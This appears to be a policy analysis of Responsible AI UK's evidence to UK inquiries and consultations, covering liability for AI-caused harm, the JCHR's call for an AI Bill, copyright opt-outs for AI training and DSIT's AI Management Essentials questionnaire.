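English courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. Joan would have had her pill if either the update or her setting had been absent, so both are causes under this test. RAi UK's search for the actual cause does little more to help a court decide between them. A court would have to ask who should have prevented the failure. The developer offered the setting and then changed the software, while Joan used a feature as intended, so the developer should pay. The answer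 might be different if she had ignored a clear warning.

Joan could still find this very hard to prove. She needs records of the software version and settings at the time, which the developer probably holds. She also needs a copy of the old software, which the update may have overwritten. Some AI products respond differently to identical inputs, so a successful rerun would not show that the machine worked the first time.

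In a negligence claim, Joan would also have to show that the developer was careless. If the machine has 20 on-off settings, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. The developer could fairly say that it couldn't test them all, and Joan would have to show that a careful developer would have tested her combination.

RAi UK admitted that such cases are "convoluted", but said research on automated reasoning provides "a robust foundation" for handling them. This is too optimistic, because formal reasoning needs an exact description of how a system behaves, which is difficult to write for a large neural network. Each of the three papers that RAi UK cited for its approach to responsibility has an author who also contributed to the evidence. RAi UK did not ask for a duty on developers to hand over their records, or for a rule that the developer is liable unless it can prove otherwise.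 Either would probably help Joan more than better reasoning software.

The courts may also need less new law than RAi UK suggested. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on accidental harm from AI under the law of England and Wales, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The taskforce concluded that the "but for" test can in principle apply to AI, and that a tool's autonomy often makes no difference to what caused the loss, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. It accepted that opaque systems can make it hard to establish why something happened. This is mostly the difficulty Joan faces, because she has a legal test but lacks the evidence to satisfy it.

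RAi UK wanted different rules for different sectors. It said insurance or compensation could cover minor harm in less critical areas, but in healthcare and aviation, "acting without knowledge of consequences" should count as a breach of duty. Taken literally, this standard is far too strict, because doctors never know all the consequences of a treatment. A duty to test for foreseeable harm and monitor the results would be more workable.

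### Sarah Kiden's oral evidence

Sarah Kiden, the human rights lead, appeared for Responsible AI UK at the inquiry's first public session on 29 October 2025. The other witnesses on her panel were Birtwistle and Kevin Fong, a doctor who presents a BBC podcast about AI. The published transcript is uncorrected.

Kiden was the most hesitant of the three about new laws. She said regulators lacked the skills to oversee AI in their own sectors, but she doubted that Britain could copy another country's rules. She quoted Professor Missy Cummings as saying that "sometimes it is good to be second". She then mentioned people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and said Britain might need to think about regulation. Birtwistle rejected the idea that people know too little about AI to regulate it. He said Parliament could start with rules it would need in any case, such as transparency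 requirements for the largest companies.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who now chairs the committee, asked for examples of AI protecting human rights, perhaps by removing barriers for disabled people. Kiden preferred to ask whether AI would infringe their rights. When Sobel pressed her for a positive example, she went back to age estimation, and he replied, "You are basically saying no". She could have mentioned that blind people already use AI to describe photographs and deaf people use it for live captions.

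She was more convincing on responsibility, telling the committee that organisations could make someone responsible for each stage of a system's life, and that buyers could refuse a tool unless its developer met their conditions. "It is possible to do that, but it is not happening right now," she said. Her suggestion is more practical than the written proposal because everyone would know who was responsible before anything went wrong. In Joan's case, a named person would have approved the update.

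Kiden also argued that governments can make big technology companies comply. She cited the European Union's common charger rule, after which Apple put USB-C ports in its phones. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and AI safety is harder to check than a charging port. Kiden told the committee that even technical experts had no good measure of AI safety.

Kiden described a Southampton study that asked people to imagine waking up in 2035 to find that their AI agent had done something extraordinary. Some participants saw little point in helping researchers design AI, because big companies would make the decisions anyway. RAi UK should take this doubt seriously, since it later recommended people's panels and user audits for the Growth Lab. Kiden's final recommendations included more public engagement, and she also wanted technologists and policymakers to discuss regulation while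 a system is still an idea.

### PROBabLE Futures on policing and the courts

PROBabLE Futures, a project that works on policing and criminal trials, also sent evidence to the inquiry. RAi UK's evidence did not discuss either subject. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald, 2025) covers the ethical, legal and technical implications of AI for human rights. Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald did not contribute to RAi UK's evidence. Their project studies probabilistic AI, which produces likelihoods, such as the chance that two faces match, and aims to give police and courts a practical framework.

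The project also advised the Ministry of Justice on software evidence in criminal trials. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors used data from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system, to convict hundreds of subpostmasters, who struggled to get the records that could have exposed the faults. In January 2025 the ministry asked for views on how courts should treat such evidence. Five researchers from Northumbria and Leicester replied for the project, according to Responsible AI UK.

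The project's other submissions, on policing, the courts and sentencing, cover most stages of the criminal justice system. Its work with the National Police Chiefs' Council and individual forces gives it practical knowledge that most academics lack. But it also relies on the cooperation of the police, which could influence its advice to the police inspectorate.

### The JCHR's report and the missing reply

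The JCHR published its report on 14 September 2026, after more than 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions. It found the law on AI "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI Bill. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out the main proposals:

- duties at every stage of an AI system's life, with stricter rules for riskier systems;
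- approval before anyone supplies or uses a high-risk system;
- a duty to tell people when AI could significantly affect them;
- a single independent regulator with power to punish wrongdoing;
- a ban on some uses, with a public consultation on the details.

The ban would also cover very powerful systems that risk widespread, serious harm, including any able to escape human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*).

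Like RAi UK, the committee wanted duties across a system's whole life, action before a system reaches the public, and better redress. These positions are common among people who work on AI and human rights, so the overlap is weak evidence that RAi UK influenced the committee. The committee often went further. RAi UK had regretted the lack of an "external advisory or oversight body" and proposed no bans in its evidence, while the committee wanted a regulator that could block a system's release.

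The JCHR and RAi UK also differed on liability. The JCHR complained that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and said responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm. Birtwistle had made almost the same argument at the first session. RAi UK's framework would let responsibility shift between developers, owners and users, depending on the facts. The committee's approach would be easier for Joan, because it starts with the company that could have tested the update. The committee's summary covers prisoner profiling and live facial recognition, which are closer to PROBabLE Futures' work, but doesn't mention RAi UK's reasoning tools or facial age estimation.

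The government missed its 14 November deadline to respond. Campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which Gina Neff, RAi UK's deputy chief executive, signed in her Cambridge role. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), had written to another committee in September, promising only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers have since decided to seek international agreement before introducing an AI law, which delays the JCHR's main demand. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's AI rules.

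## Copyright opt-outs and company self-assessment of AI

In February 2025, RAi UK responded to two government consultations, opposing the plan on copyright and supporting AIME, DSIT's self-assessment questionnaire. The government published detailed replies to both consultations about a year later, and ministers dropped both plans.

### The government's options on copyright

Copyright lets the owner of a book, song or picture decide who may copy it. Developers usually make copies when they train an AI model, so in Britain they need permission unless a legal exception applies. One exception covers data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. The largest developers train their models abroad, where UK copyright law does not apply.

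The Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024) set out four options:

- option 0: leave the law alone;
- option 1: require a licence for all training on copyright works, even when a company trains its model abroad and then offers it in Britain;
- option 2: allow data mining for any purpose without permission;
- option 3: allow data mining for any purpose unless the rights holder has opted out.

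Ministers preferred option 3. They thought option 1 would push AI development abroad and might keep some of the best models out of Britain, while option 2 would leave creators with no control. Under option 3, developers could use anything they had lawful access to, including public web pages, unless it carried an opt-out that software could read. The best-known such opt-out is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Ministers promised not to introduce the exception without workable opt-out tools and more openness from developers about their training data.

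### Why RAi UK opposed the opt-out

Responsible AI UK's *Response to the Public Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites research showing that people tend to see the default as the choice policymakers recommend, so more of them end up with it. Under option 3, developers could use a work by default, and creators would have to act to keep a right they already had. RAi UK expected freelancers to find this hardest, because they often lack the money and staff to enforce their rights. Self-employed people make up 32% of the creative workforce, compared with 14% across the economy.

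These figures measure how many people would have to opt out on their own, but not how many would fail to do so. Some website hosts already offer a tick box that blocks common AI crawlers, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). With such a tick box, an illustrator who shows her work only on her own site might need a minute to opt out.

Copies on other people's sites are a much bigger problem. RAi UK pointed out that different sites can carry conflicting statements about the same work, for example when one hosts a pirated copy. Suppose a drawing appears on five sites, and each copy has an independent 90% chance of carrying a valid opt-out. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that a developer can find an unprotected copy. With ten copies, that chance rises to 65%.

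The Intellectual Property Office had admitted this weakness and suggested that one opt-out might cover every copy of a work. Developers would then have to recognise the drawing wherever they found it. Responsible AI UK proposed standard machine-readable labels, but platforms often strip these from uploaded files. It also suggested registries that record permissions across platforms, which might work better for stray copies.

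RAi UK also warned that developers cannot remove a work from a model they have already trained. A novelist who heard about the opt-out a year late could only keep her book out of future models. She would lose nothing by the delay if developers had to ask permission first, which is a good reason not to allow use by default.

### The case against stricter copyright

Responsible AI UK still called option 3 "the least detrimental of the proposed options". Option 1 would have given creators more control, but RAi UK seems to have distrusted very strict copyright as well. It feared that large media companies would sell their archives to powerful AI companies, leaving smaller creators and developers at a disadvantage. Libraries and archives could also find it harder to digitise fragile collections when they cannot trace the rights holders.

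The UK government's later report contains some evidence for this fear. News publishers made 68% of the AI licensing deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025, and one deal between OpenAI and News Corp was worth an estimated £40 million a year. Several groups representing individual creators said they could not license their work to AI companies. But 39% of the Independent Publishers' Guild's members had sold licences or were discussing them, so smaller firms are not completely shut out. Large companies also won these deals without any new law, so leaving copyright law unchanged would not remove their advantage.

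### Training data and licences

Responsible AI UK wanted large developers to publish a summary of their training data. It thought listing every work would be impractical, so the summary would list the datasets used and state whether the material was openly available, licensed or the developer's own. Smaller firms would file simpler reports. Companies that run web crawlers would have to disclose each crawler's owner, its purpose and what it collected.

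It also wanted rights holders to be able to check whether a developer had used their work, which a summary would not let them do. The illustrator might learn that a developer had used a dataset of two billion images, but not whether her drawing was among them. Other respondents proposed a better solution, which was for developers to publish a summary and give details of individual works on request.

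RAi UK's tiered licensing model would require developers to pay for one licence to train on works and, under a second, to share any revenue they made from the model's output. RAi UK compared the second payment to music streaming. However, a streaming service can count plays of a song, while a developer usually cannot tell how much one novel among billions of inputs contributed to an answer. RAi UK suggested basing royalties on usage and outputs, but gave no formula.

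RAi UK's researchers disagreed about licensing, partly because many creators get little from existing schemes and libraries might face new fees. Figures cited by RAi UK give the sceptics some support. Collective licensing in publishing had raised more than £1.5 billion over four decades for more than 200,000 authors, publishers and visual artists, which is about £7,500 each if split evenly.

RAi UK also considered who should own what AI produces. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. One suggestion was to deny copyright when a person had contributed nothing original beyond a prompt. Another was to share copyright between the writer of an original prompt and the owners of the training works. All of them would have to consent before anyone could enforce it. This arrangement would encourage developers to get permission before training, but nobody could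 realistically collect millions of consents for a single picture.

### The government's decision on copyright

The UK government announced on 18 March 2026 that it no longer preferred the opt-out. It had received 11,520 responses, many of them based on templates. Of the respondents, 81% supported option 1, 10% supported option 0, and 3% supported the opt-out. Ministers did not adopt option 1 either, and said they would not change copyright law until they had better evidence.

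| RAi UK's advice, February 2025 | The government's position, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Avoid relying on a broad opt-out | Opt-out no longer preferred |
| Require summaries of training data, with simpler rules for small firms | Develop best practice with industry; possible legislation later |
| Make developers respect standard opt-out signals | Encourage standards led by the market; keep regulation under review |
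| Help to set up collective licensing, as some researchers wanted | No intervention in the licensing market for now |
| Extend the research exception to commercial research | Gather evidence on a focused exception, perhaps for science and research |
| Deny or share copyright in some AI output | Remove protection from works with no human author |

Critics of the opt-out disagreed about how many rights holders would use it. RAi UK and many creators expected freelancers to struggle to opt out, which would leave their work available to developers. Several AI companies expected so many rights holders to opt out that the exception would be useless. The government said it could not tell how many works would remain available.

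### How AIME worked

DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024) contains the draft questionnaire, which DSIT based on an international standard, an American risk framework and the EU's AI Act. The questionnaire was voluntary and meant mainly for small firms. DSIT intended it to assess how a company managed AI, not the quality of its products.

The draft had ten sections, covering internal processes, risks and communication. Most questions had two or three possible answers, and some answers let a company skip ahead. For example, a firm with no AI policy could go straight from the first policy question to the section on fairness. DSIT planned to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended improvements, but consulted only on the questions.

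Responsible AI UK's *Response to the DSIT Public Consultation on the AI Management Essentials Tool* (2025) welcomed the tool as a first step for small companies. Its best criticism was that a firm could answer "yes" to the questions on fairness without being fair. DSIT asked whether firms had clear definitions of fairness and ways to detect outcomes that failed to meet them. A recruitment company could define fairness as hiding applicants' sex from its software, check that it had done so, and answer "yes" to both questions. The software might still reject women more often because it marked down career breaks.

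RAi UK made a similar complaint about impact assessments. DSIT mostly asked whether a company had assessed and recorded the possible effects of its AI, not what the company had found. DSIT could fairly reply that it designed AIME to check management processes, but a buyer could easily mistake a good rating for evidence that the product was safe.

Several researchers wanted a section on accountability, including who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong. DSIT's draft partly covered this by asking whether a company's policy set out roles for managing AI and whether someone was responsible for handling complaints. Neither question would identify the person responsible for the system's results.

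RAi UK also asked to review the scoring system, which respondents could not see. Without seeing it, nobody could tell how much a weak answer would count against a company. DSIT said the ratings did not exist yet, so it may have had no scoring system to share.

Some of RAi UK's other comments were less careful. It proposed asking whether a company's policy helps staff judge if AI suits a task, which question 2.3 already covered. It also asked for an explanation of bias, which DSIT had already provided, and for examples, which was a reasonable request.

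### One question before and after

Question 2.5 in the draft was "How frequently do you review and update your AI policy?" The possible answers were twice a year or more, once a year, and less than once a year. Responsible AI UK suggested asking instead which events trigger an update, because AI changes quickly.

Suppose a recruitment agency wrote its policy for a spam filter and reviews it every January and July. In February it buys software that ranks job applicants and starts using it the next day. Under DSIT's version, the agency can choose the best answer even though its policy will not cover the new software for five months.

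RAi UK did not draft a replacement, but DSIT could have asked, "Do you review your AI policy before you start using a new kind of system?" The agency would have to answer "no" and would know what to fix. This question is better, but the agency might not notice that it needed a review if the supplier changed the software through an automatic update. Keeping the regular review as well would at least limit the delay.

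### AIME in government purchasing

DSIT was considering whether to require companies to complete AIME before selling AI to the government. Responsible AI UK supported the idea and asked DSIT to align AIME with tools its own researchers were building. It did not expect the requirement to harm competition, because many of the questions matched existing data protection duties.

That reasoning covers only part of the questionnaire. DSIT also asked companies that buy ready-made AI whether they had records of all the data used to train it. A small firm building on another company's language model often has no way to find out what data was used. RAi UK knew this, because elsewhere in the response it called the lack of openness about training data a significant problem.

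Penketh (2025), in *BCS' Response*, reported that six members of BCS, the professional body for IT, were split over AIME. Steve Sands thought it would be much less onerous than the full international standard. Gill Ringland expected it to add to small firms' workload, while large companies could point to the international standards they already met. Alan Brown did not expect it to harm competition, but warned that suppliers might give superficial answers unless government buyers had the expertise to question them.

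Brown's warning is a serious problem for RAi UK's position, because a company that needs a government contract has an obvious reason to answer "yes", while one that fills in AIME for its own benefit has little reason to lie. RAi UK suggested making AIME part of companies' existing audits, which could help, but it did not make an independent check a condition of using AIME in purchasing.

According to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), the overwhelming majority of respondents to the consultation agreed that a purchasing requirement would encourage good practice. But unlike RAi UK, most also thought it could harm competition by burdening small firms. Many believed DSIT could reduce this harm, for example by asking less of small firms or introducing the requirement gradually.

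DSIT decided not to publish AIME, so it would not become a purchasing requirement. The department planned simpler guidance for small firms that use AI.

| RAi UK's advice, February 2025 | DSIT's reply, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Explain vague terms and give examples | Agreed that clear definitions and case studies could help |
| Ask what triggers a policy update | No specific commitment |
| Add questions on accountability | No specific commitment |
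| Let researchers review the scoring and recommendations | Questionnaire dropped; templates and online tools possible for future guidance |
| Ask how companies evaluate AI systems | Would consider technical guidance on finding and monitoring risks |
| Keep the references to UK law and standards | Thought it inappropriate to link to specific laws or standards |
| Use AIME in government purchasing | Rejected |

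### Agreement and influence

RAi UK's advice is very unlikely to have changed the government's decision on the copyright opt-out. Thousands of people opposed the plan, and many used a template letter warning that small creators were the least likely to opt out. University College London's Institute of Brand and Innovation Law raised the same questions as RAi UK about the timing of opt-outs and copies on different sites. Parliament had also debated the issue and passed a law requiring ministers to report on it.

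The match between RAi UK's response and the government's decision is weak evidence that the response was decisive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 10% chance that the response was decisive, in which case the government was certain to drop the opt-out. If the response was not decisive, there was still a 90% chance that the government would drop it. After the announcement, the observer should raise the 10% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 11%. If the government had instead made a change that was only 5% likely without RAi UK, the estimate would rise to about 69%.

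A careful expert response could count for more than a thousand identical letters, because a consultation is not a vote. More than 90% of respondents to the copyright consultation wanted developers to disclose their training sources, but ministers did not require it. To show influence, RAi UK would need more specific evidence, such as an official crediting its argument or a new policy adopting an unusual proposal it had made.

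The AIME decision is stronger evidence, but it supports the opposite conclusion. RAi UK wanted DSIT to improve the questionnaire and use it in purchasing, and DSIT did neither. It is unclear whether DSIT counted RAi UK's response, because the published version of that response is dated five days after the consultation closed and DSIT did not name the 65 respondents whose answers it analysed.

DSIT dropped AIME mainly because one questionnaire could not suit companies of every size and role. RAi UK had suggested a shorter questionnaire, but not separate versions for different kinds of company. In the BCS response, Penketh had recorded Luke Farley's view that people who use chatbots and people who build models have very different needs.
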